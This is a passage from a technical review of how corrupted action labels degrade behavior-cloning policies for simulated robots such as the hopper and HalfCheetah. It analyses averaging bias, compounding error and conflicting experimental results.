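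The difference persists even when the model fits all the noise. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues, 2020) studies linear models with many more features than training examples. It shows that, under some conditions, the same fitted model classifies new examples well but predicts their numerical values about as badly as a model that always outputs zero. Fitting noise in this setting can shrink the true signal almost to nothing while preserving its sign. If the right answer is +1 and the model outputs 0.1, the class is right but the squared error is 0.81. Similarly, a hopper that needs a torque of 0.6 and gets 0.06 is pushed in the right direction but too weakly to hop. *Harmless interpolation in regression and classification with structured features* (2021) extends the result to kernel methods.

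Later work showed that this tolerance has limits. Mallinar and colleagues found that image classifiers trained to fit every label had an error that more data did not remove, and that this error rose roughly one for one with the share of flipped labels. They also argue that many of the reassuring theoretical results require the number of input dimensions to grow with the amount of data. A robot has a fixed number of joints, so those results may not apply to robots.

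*Benign Overfitting in Classification* (2022) likewise found that random labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, harmed networks that fully fit their training data, but wider networks were harmed less. A network's having many weights is therefore not enough to show that memorization ruined a policy, and a smaller network wouldn't necessarily have done better.

### Other kinds of policy

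A policy that outputs a single action and trains on squared error learns the conditional mean. Other policies output a probability distribution, and the same bad records affect them differently. The table shows what each would learn from unlimited data for the torque of 0.6, when a fifth of the records contain a random ±1.

| Policy | What it learns | What it does when it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Single action, squared error | 0.48 | Always applies 0.48 |
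| Gaussian with a learned variance | Mean 0.48, standard deviation 0.51 | Applies 0.48 if it uses the mean; if it samples, the torque has the wrong sign about 17% of the time |
| Discrete torque levels | 80% at 0.6, 10% at each limit | Applies 0.6 if it takes the most likely level; is wrong 20% of the time if it samples |
| Diffusion or another multimodal policy | The same three values in the same shares | Is wrong about 20% of the time |

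The Gaussian policy has the same wrong mean as the squared-error policy, and its standard deviation widens to cover the bad records. Zero-mean noise would leave the mean correct but still widen the distribution, making the sampled actions less steady. A learned variance also encourages memorization more than squared error does, because the likelihood of a record grows without limit if the network's mean matches the recorded action exactly and its variance there shrinks toward zero.

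Kobayashi and Enomoto (2021), in *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset*, trained a Gaussian policy of this kind to drive an electric wheelchair from camera images. In two of the 82 training runs, the driver deliberately zigzagged or failed to halt at a stop sign. The standard policy did not learn to stop. A policy trained on the same data with a modified loss, which gives little weight to unlikely records, did learn to stop, so the small data set cannot be the only reason for the failure.

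Simple averaging doesn't explain the wheelchair result very well. If about one run in forty drives past the sign, the average command there should be only a few percent of the bad run's speed. Either the network fitted the bad runs more closely than an average would, or the correct stopping behavior was so hard to learn that a little interference was enough. (The driver really carried out these mistakes, so the later images in those runs differ too.)

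Discrete policies divide the torque range into levels and learn a probability for each, which turns cloning into classification. Taking the most likely level recovers the classifier's tolerance of corrupted labels. With random ±1 errors, the right level remains the most likely until ε reaches two thirds. This tolerance comes from choosing the largest probability, not from the training loss. Huang and Lederer (2021), in *DeepMoM*, describe cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, as sensitive to corrupted samples, just as squared error is. The learned probabilities are therefore wrong here too, even when the policy chooses the right level.

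That protection can disappear if the expert's actions vary. Suppose the correct torques for similar states spread evenly over ten neighboring levels, with 8 percent of the records in each. The bad records put 10 percent at each torque limit, so a limit becomes the most likely level and the policy picks a wrong action every time. Coarser levels would avoid this but make the control less precise.

Sampling from a discrete policy removes the protection entirely. If the policy samples the hopper's three torques separately, and each is wrong 20 percent of the time, at least one is wrong in about 49 percent of steps (1 - 0.8³), compared with only 20 percent of records in the corrupted file.

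Diffusion policies can represent several separate actions for one state. During training, the program adds Gaussian noise to a recorded action and the network learns to predict that noise. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and removes it in steps until an action remains. Keeping actions separate helps when an expert passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, because the average of the two would hit it. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) notes more generally that the squared-error average of separate modes may match no demonstrated action. With corrupted data, though, the policy also learns the wrong actions as separate modes. If it fits the data perfectly, it applies the right torque most of the time and a full-strength wrong one otherwise.

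*Diffusion-2BC* adds that a finite network trained with squared error may predict one mode instead of the average. This is a defect when both modes are valid, but with corrupted data it would help if the network predicted the expert's mode.

Chen and colleagues compared three types of policy on the object-lifting task with Gaussian noise. They also trained each type on data that their own method had repaired, which is the closest that comparison comes to a clean baseline. The third type, implicit behavior cloning, scores state-action pairs and picks the action with the best score.

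| Policy | Noisy data | Repaired data |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning with squared error | 44.4% | 90.5% |
| Diffusion policy | 25.8% | 97.4% |
| Implicit behavior cloning | 3.0% | 44.6% |

The diffusion policy was the best of the three on repaired data but clearly worse than plain cloning on noisy data. Implicit cloning lost the largest share of its success, though it was weak to begin with. The noise in this test clustered around the true values rather than forming a separate group of wrong actions, so the experiment shows that a more expressive policy can reproduce scatter that plain cloning partly averages away. Replacing a fifth of the actions with ±1 would test whether such a policy also reproduces a separate group of wrong actions.

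## Why does a small error in the actions cost so much return?

At ε = 0.1, random replacement lowers a learned torque of 0.6 only to 0.54. An error this small can still make a hopper fall, because a policy chooses up to a thousand sets of torques in one run, and each choice changes the state from which it makes the next one. Small errors can die out, add up or grow, depending on how the robot and the policy interact.

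### How an error compounds

Suppose a cloned hopper starts in the same state as the expert but pushes slightly too weakly, so it leans a little further forward. At the next step, gravity increases the extra lean while the policy's response reduces it. If the policy responds as the expert would, the extra lean soon disappears. If it again pushes too weakly, the lean may grow, and the next action starts from a worse state.

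Near the expert's path, a simple recurrence describes this. Let d_t be the gap between the cloned robot's state and the expert's at step t, and let e_t be the effect of the policy's action error at that step. Then

d_{t+1} = c·d_t + e_t

The loop factor c is the share of the gap that would remain after one step if the expert were in control. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) uses matrices in place of c because a real robot can deviate in many directions.

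If the action error is the same at every step and c is between 0 and 1, the gap levels off at e/(1 - c). This limit is 5e for c = 0.8 and 50e for c = 0.98. If c is 1, the gap grows by e at every step, and if c is greater than 1, it grows exponentially.

When a policy responds too weakly, part of its error is proportional to the gap d_t, which effectively raises c. Corruption that weakens the learned response can therefore make a stable loop unstable.

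### A one-dimensional illustration

The following system is an invented illustration, not a model of any robot. Its state s is a single number, which should stay at zero, and its action is u:

s' = 1.1s + u

Without control, any deviation grows by 10 percent per step. An expert that applies u = -0.3s shrinks it by 20 percent per step, since s' = 0.8s.

If a fraction ε of the recorded actions is replaced with random values that average zero, the conditional-mean formula shows that cloning with unlimited data learns u = -0.3(1 - ε)s. The loop factor becomes 1.1 - 0.3(1 - ε) = 0.8 + 0.3ε, which reaches 1 at ε = 2/3, so this system remains stable as long as fewer than two thirds of the actions are corrupted. If the corrupted records instead contain the expert's action with its sign reversed, the learned response is -0.3(1 - 2ε)s, the loop factor is 0.8 + 0.6ε, and the limit falls to 1/3.

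A weaker expert, u = -0.12s, also keeps the system stable, with a loop factor of 0.98. A clone trained on its clean data would work too, only more slowly. With zero-mean replacement, the factor becomes 0.98 + 0.12ε and reaches 1 at ε = 1/6. The same kind of corruption therefore destabilizes the weaker expert's clone at 17 percent and the stronger expert's at 67 percent.

For an expert u = -ks with loop factor c, the limit for zero-mean replacement is (1 - c)/k, where 1 - c is the stability margin and k is the strength of the expert's response, which corruption weakens. A one-dimensional system whose deviations shrink without any control would stay stable under any amount of zero-mean replacement, because it is stable even when the policy does nothing.

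The table shows the weaker expert at increasing values of ε. The second-to-last column assumes a random push with a standard deviation of 0.01 at every step. The last column assumes a starting deviation of 0.01 and a run that ends when the deviation reaches 1.

| ε | Learned response | Loop factor | Typical deviation under random pushes | Steps before the run ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -0.120s | 0.980 | 0.05 | Never ends early |
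| 0.10 | -0.108s | 0.992 | 0.08 | Never ends early |
| 0.15 | -0.102s | 0.998 | 0.16 | Never ends early |
| 0.20 | -0.096s | 1.004 | Keeps growing | 1,154 |
| 0.25 | -0.090s | 1.010 | Keeps growing | 463 |
| 0.30 | -0.084s | 1.016 | Keeps growing | 291 |

If each step earns a reward of 1 and a run lasts at most 1,000 steps, the return without pushes stays at 1,000 up to ε = 0.20 and drops to 463 at ε = 0.25. The learned response weakens by only about 6 percent between those two values, so a gradual change in the policy can produce a sudden fall in return. With random pushes, problems start at a smaller ε, because the typical deviation has already tripled by ε = 0.15.

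Directed corruption can end a run well before the loop becomes unstable. If corruption sets a tenth of the recorded actions to -1, the policy learns a steady push of -0.1 on top of its weakened response. When the policy is cloned from the stronger expert, the state settles at about -0.59, inside the limit of -1. When it is cloned from the weaker expert, the state would settle at -12.5, so it passes the limit after 11 steps and the run ends.

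Memorized records affect the policy in only a few places, so they act more like occasional shoves. Ten steps after a shove, 11 percent of the deviation remains with the stronger expert and 82 percent with the weaker one. A wide margin therefore helps against both kinds of damage.

A hopper is more complicated than this. It can deviate in many directions at once, and because its torques are limited, no allowed action can keep it from falling once it leans too far. Much of its torque also drives the hop itself, so shrinking every torque by a fifth changes the gait as well as weakening the corrections.

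### General bounds and their assumptions

Ross and Bagnell (2010) bounded how much small errors can reduce return, without modeling a particular robot. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) restate this classical bound in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. Suppose a run lasts H steps (the horizon), each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and p is the average probability per step that the policy's action differs from the expert's in states the expert visits. The lost return is then at most on the order of pH².

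The square arises because a longer run gives more chances for a mistake and more reward to lose after it. A mistake at step t can forfeit the reward from all H - t remaining steps. If each step has probability p of a mistake, the expected loss over the run is at most about pH²/2, so doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples this limit. With H = 1,000 and p = 0.0001, only about one run in ten contains a mistake, but the expected loss can still reach about 50.

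This is a worst case in which the robot never recovers, but Ross and Bagnell found a three-state system that reaches it. If the robot recovers from each mistake after losing a fixed amount of return, the expected loss grows only in proportion to H.

The classical bound is of little use for corrupted torques. At p = 0.001, it already allows a 1,000-step run to lose its whole return. A network trained with squared error also almost never outputs exactly the expert's torque, so p is close to 1 even when the data is clean and the robot runs well.

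Foster and colleagues showed that the quadratic growth isn't inevitable. When the expert is deterministic and the policy is trained with the log-likelihood objective, they bound the lost return by roughly R·log|Π|/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and R is the largest possible total reward. The horizon H affects this bound only through R. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = H and the bound grows linearly with the horizon.

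The argument is simplest when the candidate policies are also deterministic. A candidate that departs from the expert in a share q of runs matches all n demonstrations with probability (1 - q)^n. When n is large, only candidates with q below about log|Π|/n are likely to match them all. A run that contains a mistake loses at most R in return. Because the argument counts these runs rather than individual steps, the bound on lost return has no separate factor for run length.

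The result holds only if the expert is among the candidate policies and the same policy is used at every step. With a separate policy for each step, the extra factor of H reappears. Growth can also become quadratic again if the expert acts randomly and every step earns a reward. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no offline method could beat quadratic growth without more knowledge of the environment. That claim now looks too broad for their own setting, which uses one network for all steps.

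Above all, the demonstrations must be clean. In the argument for deterministic candidates, a single wrong record is enough to disqualify the expert itself, because the expert no longer agrees with all the data. (When the expert is noisy, the number of demonstrations needed can even grow exponentially with the horizon, as Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, prove.)

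*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) examines a further difficulty with continuous actions. A learner can estimate a smooth function from n exact examples with an error of about 1/n and still almost never output exactly the right value. Guarantees that rely on exact matches therefore don't apply to policies that output torques, and the small errors that remain can compound.

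A small error in the actions can grow exponentially with the horizon H, even in problems that look easy. In one constructed family of problems, the expert is smooth and deterministic, the data contains no errors, and the effect of any disturbance dies out exponentially, both with the expert in control and with no control at all. The learner doesn't know the dynamics and returns a smooth policy that uses only the current state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. On at least one problem in the family, the error when the policy runs is about 1.05^H times the best achievable error on the expert's states, apart from constant factors and up to a ceiling. For H = 100, that multiplier is about 130.

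The construction uses two systems that need different responses to a sideways push. The expert's runs contain no such push after the opening step, so the recorded data looks the same for both systems. Near the expert's path, any smooth policy responds to a push in one particular way, which amplifies the push in at least one of the two systems. In a simulation of this construction, the cloned policy performed worse as training went on, even while its error on held-out expert data fell.

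If the system may be unstable without control, the multiplier grows to 2^H and no offline algorithm can avoid it. But this theorem covers only runs of up to ½e^(d/8) steps, where d is the number of state dimensions. Liu and colleagues say their robots' observations have around 30 dimensions, which would allow about 21 steps. The theorem shows that exponential growth is possible, but doesn't establish it for a 1,000-step run of the hopper.

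Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that the error of plain behavior cloning grows only about linearly with H if the states in the demonstrations are smoothly spread out in every direction and the expert keeps the system stable. The bound includes the factor 1/(1 - ρ)², where ρ is the rate at which a disturbance shrinks under the expert, so the bound is much weaker when the stability margin is narrow. It also requires the policy's error on the expert's states to be below a threshold. More clean data can bring the error below that threshold, but the bias from a fixed ε stays the same however much data one adds.

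### Why cloning still works on clean data

Liu and colleagues suggested that compounding error may matter little on their robots, because cloning succeeded on clean data. If they are right, compounding error seems an odd explanation for why the same robots' performance collapses at 10 or 20 percent corruption.

The evidence on clean data does support them. Foster and colleagues trained policies for a two-legged walker in MuJoCo, a different physics simulator, and varied the run length. When rewards were scaled to make runs of different lengths comparable, the loss relative to the expert did not depend on run length.

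The one-dimensional illustration shows how cloning can succeed on clean data and fail on corrupted data. If cloning gets the weaker expert's response wrong by 1 percent, the loop factor rises from 0.98 to 0.9812, with no noticeable effect. Random replacement at ε = 0.2 makes the response wrong by 20 percent and raises the factor above 1, making the loop unstable. Success on clean data shows only that the errors of clean cloning are smaller than the stability margin.

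The two failures also differ in where the policy goes wrong. In the usual account of compounding error, the policy is accurate in states the expert visited and becomes inaccurate when the robot drifts into unfamiliar ones. A policy trained on randomly replaced actions makes consistent errors even in the expert's own states, because nearly all its torques are too small. In the illustration, it is no worse in unfamiliar states, and it fails because its corrections are too weak everywhere.

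Errors at every visited state therefore remove the contradiction, but they don't prove that feedback caused the collapse. The stronger expert in the illustration has the same proportional error at ε = 0.2, but its loop remains comfortably stable at 0.86. Feedback explains the collapse only if the simulated robots have narrow stability margins, and inferring those margins from the collapse would be circular.

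Zhang and colleagues provide some independent evidence from tests of action chunking, in which the policy outputs several actions at once and the robot carries them out without checking its state in between. Chunking performed very badly on HalfCheetah in MuJoCo, which they attribute to the robot's instability without feedback. But longer chunks raised the success rate on a simulated arm that had to hang up a tool. A fast low-level controller tracked the commanded positions, which kept the arm stable between the policy's decisions.

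This suggests that HalfCheetah depends on frequent correction much more than the arm does. It doesn't show how much weaker the corrections could be before HalfCheetah fails. Liu and colleagues also used a different simulator and different experts.

A more direct test would compare a corrupted policy's return with the expert's over the first 50 steps, the first 200 and the full 1,000. The return lost per step should soon level off if weak torques merely slow the robot down, but should keep growing until the robot falls if the errors compound.

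### Large swings at nearly equal training loss

Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) found further evidence that these robots are sensitive when they studied behavior cloning on clean data in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, updates a network's weights from small random batches of records. They made the task as easy as they could, with 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, deterministic experts, and a network of the same type as the expert's.

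On the two-legged walker, the error on held-out records fell smoothly during training while the return fluctuated widely. Policies one update apart could have very different returns. Block and colleagues then took a policy that performed well and changed its weights slightly along two random gradient directions. The return, averaged over 20 runs at each point, jumped erratically, while the error on held-out records changed almost linearly. They found similar behavior on the hopper, HalfCheetah, Ant and a simulated humanoid.

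The swings continued even when the researchers supplied fresh demonstrations at every training step, so a lack of data wasn't the cause. Changing the network's size and adding standard regularization didn't stop them. Larger batches, a rapidly shrinking step size and averaging the weights over many updates all helped, and all three reduce the random variation from one update to the next. Block and colleagues concluded that the control loop amplifies this variation.

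Two policies with nearly the same average action error can therefore differ greatly in return, so training loss is a poor guide to how much harm the corruption has done. For the same reason, part of the difference between neighboring points on Liu and colleagues' curves could be due to chance in the last few training updates.

Corruption may also make the swings larger. With clean data from a deterministic expert, the error on each record approaches zero late in training, so the updates become small. Suppose instead that the expert's torque is 0.6, but a random ±1 replaces it in a fifth of the records. A network that outputs the average, 0.48, still misses the good records by 0.12 and the bad ones by 0.52 or 1.48. Each batch contains a different mix of good and bad records, so the weights keep changing. This could lower the return even if the network memorized none of the corrupted records.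 This is a conjecture, since Block and colleagues used only clean data.

### Helpful disturbance and harmful labels

Pushing a robot off course during data collection can improve the learned policy if the file contains the right response. In the procedure that Zhang and colleagues study, the expert chooses an action and the system adds random noise before the robot carries it out, but the file stores the action that the expert chose. The noise moves the robot to a slightly wrong state, and the next record contains the expert's response to that state.

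Undisturbed demonstrations contain few examples of the expert correcting a deviation, because a good expert rarely needs to. In the one-dimensional illustration, the stronger expert reduces any deviation to about 1 percent of its original size within 20 steps. Most records in a long run therefore have s close to zero, where a weak response and a strong one give almost the same action. Random pushes keep s away from zero, which makes the expert's response much easier to learn.

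On HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of labeling runs disturbed by large noise, about 0.4 for each joint on a scale from -1 to 1. Labeling the runs with the expert's intended actions improved the cloned policy, but labeling them with the noisy actions the robot carried out led to a result they called "catastrophic".

The noise had a mean of zero, so apart from any clipping it shouldn't have shifted the average action. The harm more likely came from scatter that training failed to average out, as with the hand tasks of Xu and colleagues. The policy may have memorized the noise, it may have had too little data, or its weights may never have settled.

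Zhang and colleagues also prove an error bound for policies trained on correctly labeled demonstrations, half of them disturbed. If the dynamics and policies are smooth and the expert keeps the system stable, the policy's squared error when it runs is at most about H/σ² times its squared error on the demonstrations, where σ is the size of the noise. Larger disturbances therefore help, up to a limit set by how smooth the system is. The mixture includes undisturbed runs because noise also shifts the robot's average path, so a policy trained only on disturbed runs may follow the expert's normal path less well. In their HalfCheetah tests, the share of undisturbed runs mattered little once there were enough disturbed ones.

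Liu and colleagues' corruption is the reverse of this procedure, since their robots carried out the right actions but the file stored the wrong ones. Disturbing the robots more would not fix the data, because replacing actions with zero-mean values weakens the learned response no matter how widely the recorded states are spread.

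## Why do experiments disagree about how bad it is?

Liu and colleagues found that robots trained by behavior cloning fell short of the expert when 10 or 20 percent of recorded actions were wrong. In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (2023), Yang, Zhong and colleagues corrupted 30 percent of their data and reported that behavior cloning lost only 0.4 percent of its score on average. Both groups tested a hopper, Walker2D and HalfCheetah, although in different simulators. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the groups introduced different errors, used different amounts of data and averaged the scores differently.

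### Where the 0.4 percent comes from

Yang and colleagues took their data from D4RL, a public collection of recordings for offline reinforcement learning. Their main tests used its "medium-replay" files, which were recorded while a Soft Actor-Critic controller was still learning and so contain both clumsy and competent behavior. They repeated the tests on "medium-expert" files, in which half the runs come from an expert and half from a middling controller.

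To corrupt the actions, they picked 30 percent of the steps at random and changed each action a to

â = a + λ · std(a)

Here std(a) is the standard deviation of that action over the whole file, and λ is a random number between -1 and 1, drawn separately for each torque. They corrupted states and next states with the same formula, and replaced rewards with random values between -30 and 30. They then ran the trained policies in a clean simulator, with four training seeds per test.

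Corrupting each of four data fields on three robots gives twelve tests. Plain cloning doesn't use rewards or next states, so six of the twelve left its training data unchanged. As expected, its published score on each robot is exactly the same for corrupted rewards as for corrupted next states. Those rows therefore serve as its clean baseline. A score of 0 again means a random policy and 100 an expert, and the ± is the spread over seeds.

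| File and robot | Clean (from the reward rows) | 30% of states noisy | 30% of actions noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay, HalfCheetah | 35.8 ± 0.9 | 33.4 ± 1.8 | 36.2 ± 0.3 |
| Medium-replay, Walker2D | 16.0 ± 7.4 | 9.6 ± 3.9 | 18.1 ± 2.1 |
| Medium-replay, hopper | 19.5 ± 3.4 | 21.5 ± 2.9 | 22.8 ± 7.0 |
| Medium-expert, HalfCheetah | 59.9 ± 3.3 | 51.6 ± 2.9 | 61.2 ± 5.6 |
| Medium-expert, Walker2D | 97.9 ± 15.4 | 106.2 ± 1.7 | 89.5 ± 17.3 |
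| Medium-expert, hopper | 52.4 ± 1.5 | 52.7 ± 1.6 | 50.4 ± 1.5 |

On the medium-replay files, the average score rose by 8.1 percent with noisy actions and fell by 9.5 percent with noisy states. The reported 0.4 percent drop is the average of those two changes and two zeros from tests that could not have affected cloning. It is small because the rise and fall nearly cancel, and the zeros halve what remains.

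The result is still worth taking seriously, because the robots tolerated noise in 30 percent of the actions. The apparent gain is within the spread between seeds, so the most reasonable interpretation is that this noise made no measurable difference.

Yang and colleagues also tested directed changes, with the same corruption fraction and size limit. Instead of drawing λ at random, they searched for the change that scored lowest on a pretrained value function, which estimates future reward. The reported average loss for cloning rose to 13.4 percent, although half of those tests again left cloning's data unchanged. In the action tests alone, the average score fell from 23.8 to 11.6. A corruption fraction of 0.3 can therefore leave the score unchanged or halve it on the same robots, depending on the direction of the errors.

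### A guarantee that does not explain the result

Yang and colleagues accompanied their experiments with a theorem about implicit Q-learning (IQL). IQL estimates how good each recorded action was and then clones the data, giving better actions more weight. When they removed this weighted cloning step and improved the policy directly from the value estimates, the score dropped to nearly zero. They concluded that IQL is robust because it learns the policy by supervised learning.

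The theorem compares the policy that IQL learns from clean data with the one it learns from corrupted data. The difference in their discounted returns is at most

√(2M) · R/(1-γ)² · (√e₁ + √e₂) + 2R/(1-γ)² · √(Mζ/N)

R is the largest reward per step. γ is the discount factor, set to 0.99 in their experiments, so a reward one step later counts for 1 percent less. The terms e₁ and e₂ are the ordinary imitation errors on the clean and corrupted data, which usually shrink as the data grows. M measures how well the data covers the actions and states that matter, and is at least 1. N is the number of records, and ζ is the total corruption across them.

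For wrong states and actions, a record's contribution to ζ is the logarithm of the ratio between how often an action occurs in that state in the corrupted file and how often it occurs under the clean policy. The ratio is taken for the action, and in the direction, that makes it largest. Wrong rewards and next states contribute a separate term, which is multiplied in the proof by β, the strength of IQL's preference for good actions. Setting β to zero removes this term and gives plain cloning, which uses neither rewards nor next states.

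The last term shrinks to zero if ζ grows more slowly than N, which Yang and colleagues call a mild assumption. This assumption holds for a fixed batch of 100 bad records in a growing file, but not for a sensor that corrupts a constant share of its readings. If a share ε of the records is wrong and each adds k to ζ, then ζ = kεN. The N cancels, so the term stays at √(Mkε) however much data one collects. Yang and colleagues also give √ε as the order of the error when they compare their theorem with earlier work on a constant corrupted fraction.

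The constants also make the bound too loose to explain a small loss, because total failure would be as consistent with it as the experimental results are. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible discounted return is 100R, while the factor in front of the last square root is 20,000R. Even with M = 1, that term drops below 100R only if ζ/N is under 1 in 40,000. At ε = 0.3 and k = 1, it is about 11,000R, or 110 times the largest possible return. If an expert always takes the same action in a state and someone replaces it with another, the ratio is infinite and the theorem gives no limit.

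### A reported loss of 80 percent

Pandian and Baheri report much heavier damage. They used the "medium" D4RL files for HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2D, corrupted 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of the trajectories, and averaged over five seeds. They report that plain cloning keeps about 1 - 0.8ε of its clean return, where ε is the fraction of trajectories corrupted, so it would keep about a fifth if every trajectory were corrupted.

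Their own method weights each trajectory before cloning it. A classifier (the discriminator) learns to tell the verified reference trajectories from those in the main file. If it assigns a trajectory probability d of being from the reference set, the weight is d/(1 - d), which estimates how many times as common that trajectory is in clean data as in the file. At ε = 0.2, a clean trajectory should get a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and an obviously corrupted one should get nearly zero. The program keeps the weights between 0.001 and 2, then multiplies each trajectory's cloning loss by its weight.

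Several of the reported results are inconsistent. The formula gives 68 percent retention at ε = 0.4 and doesn't fall to 50 percent until ε = 0.625, but Pandian and Baheri write that plain cloning falls below 50 percent at about ε = 0.4.

The formula also cannot be an average over the four kinds of corruption. Flipped rewards cannot affect plain cloning, so an average loss of 80 percent at ε = 1 would require losses averaging 107 percent from the other three kinds. The losses reported in the text are smaller: 40 to 50 percent for shuffled next states, and 31 percent for noisy states on Walker2D (a fall from 6,500 to 4,500). The formula could at most describe noisy actions, for which HalfCheetah fell to about 2,500.

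The loss from shuffled next states could still be real if the program keeps a single list of states. Xu and colleagues store one sequence of states per trajectory, while Yang and colleagues store the next state separately in each record.

In the theory, limiting the weights adds no bias only if the upper limit is at least 1/(1 - ε), and the experiments break this condition. A limit of 2 is high enough up to ε = 0.5, but ε = 0.6 needs 2.5 and ε = 0.8 needs 5. Raising the limit also increases one of the error terms, which grows with the square of one plus the limit. That factor is 9 for a limit of 2 and 121 for a limit of 10, which ε = 0.9 would need. The claim that the guarantee doesn't depend on the amount of contamination is therefore misleading.

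Violating the condition may not matter much in practice. If every clean trajectory gets the maximum weight of 2 and every corrupted one gets 0.001, the clean ones dominate the loss even at ε = 0.8, and the best policy is nearly the same as with the correct weights.

The result at ε = 1 is a more serious problem. On HalfCheetah, the weighted method reportedly stays above 10,000 with noisy actions in every trajectory. Pandian and Baheri say they use the reference set strictly for weighting, so the policy trains only on the main file. Every trajectory in that file is corrupted by the same recipe, so there are no good ones to favor. Each long trajectory averages over hundreds of noisy steps, so they should all look about equally bad and get about equal weights. Equal weights only multiply the whole loss by a constant, which doesn't change which policy minimizes it, so the weighted method should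 do about as badly as plain cloning. The fourfold difference between the two methods suggests that clean trajectories got into the policy's training data, or that the program differs from the description in some other way.

The returns also look too high for the files, and one above 10,000 from corrupted medium data is hard to believe. D4RL gives a score of 100 to a return of about 12,135 on HalfCheetah and 4,592 on Walker2D. In published results, cloning the clean HalfCheetah medium file typically scores a little above 40, a return of about 5,000. Even with the medium-expert file, which is half expert data, cloning scored 59.9 in Yang and colleagues' tests, a return of about 7,200.

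The Walker2D result is even stranger, because the reported return of 6,500 is about 40 percent higher than that of D4RL's own expert. Returns in this range are physically possible, since Chen and colleagues report 6,168 for a simulated walker that learned from repaired recordings of a different expert. Perhaps Pandian and Baheri trained on expert recordings, which they mention as the source of the reference set. But the figures can't be correct as labeled. Their experiments support the general claim that heavy action noise hurts cloning, but the slope of 0.8 deserves little trust.

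### How the experiments differ

The table compares the three set-ups. The last column shows whether anyone has varied each feature while cloning from corrupted data, with most other things held fixed.

| Difference | Liu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Pandian and Baheri | Tested for plain cloning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of action error | Replacement | Additive, average zero | Additive, average zero before clipping | No direct comparison |
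| Size of the error | Torque limits, or any value between them | At most 1 standard deviation of that action | Standard deviation of 0.8 times the action range | Partly: doubled noise lowered scores on two robots |
| Clean data | Expert | Controller still learning; half expert in a second test | Labeled medium, but returns suggest better | Partly: action noise still cost little with better data |
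| Amount of data | 5,000 to 80,000 pairs | Full D4RL files | D4RL files | Yes for replacement; approximately for additive noise |
| Unit corrupted | Single pairs | Single steps | Whole trajectories | No |
| Network | Three layers of 500 units | Two layers of 256 units | Two layers of 256 units | No |
| Training length | 200 passes through the data | 3 million updates | Not given | No |
| Normalization | Raw returns | Scores from 0 to 100; noise scaled to each action's spread | Raw returns and percentages of the clean return | State normalization tested only on IQL |

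The network listed for Yang and colleagues is the one they describe for IQL and their own method, but plain cloning may have used a different one. State normalization rescales each state feature to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. It helped IQL in most of their tests with corrupted data, though earlier work had found little benefit on clean data. It could also help cloning by keeping features with large values from dominating the network's input.

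### The size and direction of the errors

The next table puts the different recipes on a common scale by applying each to a correct torque of 0.6. For Yang and colleagues' noise, it assumes no clipping and a standard deviation of 0.6 for the torque over the whole file, which is about what torques spread evenly between the limits would have. For Pandian and Baheri, it assumes that the action range means the full width from -1 to 1.

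| Recipe | ε | Average squared error over all records | Average recorded torque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement with ±1 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Replacement, uniform between the limits | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Additive, up to 1 standard deviation | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Additive, up to 2 standard deviations | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Additive Gaussian with clipping | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Additive Gaussian with clipping | 1 | 0.73 | 0.28 |

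By this measure, Yang and colleagues' main test contained less than a seventh of the squared error in Liu and colleagues' harsher test, despite its larger ε (30 percent against 20 percent). It also didn't change the average torque. Comparing the two tests by ε is therefore close to meaningless.

The doubled noise is a better comparison because it adds about as much squared error as uniform replacement at ε = 0.2. Yang and colleagues tested it on Walker2D and the hopper, again with medium-replay data. With noisy actions, cloning's score fell from 16.0 to 13.3 on Walker2D and from 19.5 to 16.0 on the hopper, about 17 percent on each. This is weak evidence, because the Walker2D drop is small next to the spread between seeds and the hopper drop is only slightly larger than the spread. Still, the results suggest that the size of the noise matters even when its average is zero.

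The conditional-mean argument implies that replacement should do more harm than additive noise of equal size, and the directed test with the pretrained value function supports the part about direction. But nobody seems to have compared the two by corrupting the same expert file each way and training the same network on each version.

### The amount of data and the size of the network

If additive noise only scatters the records around the right action, its effect should fade as the file grows. We can roughly test this by comparing Xu and colleagues' experiments with Yang and colleagues'. The two teams share three members and used the same noise formula, corruption fraction and three medium-replay files. The main difference is that Xu and colleagues kept only 10 percent of the trajectories.

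On the full files, noisy actions raised cloning's average score from 23.8 to 25.7. On the reduced files, they lowered it by about a quarter, from 10.6 to 8.1, and the drops on HalfCheetah and Walker2D were larger than the spread between seeds. The noise was the same in both cases, so it probably lowered scores on the reduced files because they had less data.

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, cloning from demonstrations with replaced actions did not improve with more data, even at 80,000 pairs. A shifted average explains this difference well, because more data doesn't correct the shift.

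Network size is an alternative explanation. D4RL's medium-replay file for the hopper has about 400,000 steps, or 1.2 million recorded torques. A network with two layers of 256 units has only about 70,000 weights for this robot and could not memorize them all. Liu and colleagues' network had about half a million weights for 180,000 torques. Cutting the D4RL file to a tenth leaves about 120,000 torques, which also makes memorization easier. The comparison with Xu and colleagues therefore shows that the amount of data matters for additive noise, but not whether ordinary sampling error or memorization did the harm.

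Long training alone doesn't seem to cause the damage. Yang and colleagues trained for 3 million updates of 256 records each, or about 1,900 passes through the hopper file. Liu and colleagues made 200 passes through theirs and saw far more damage.

### The quality of the clean data

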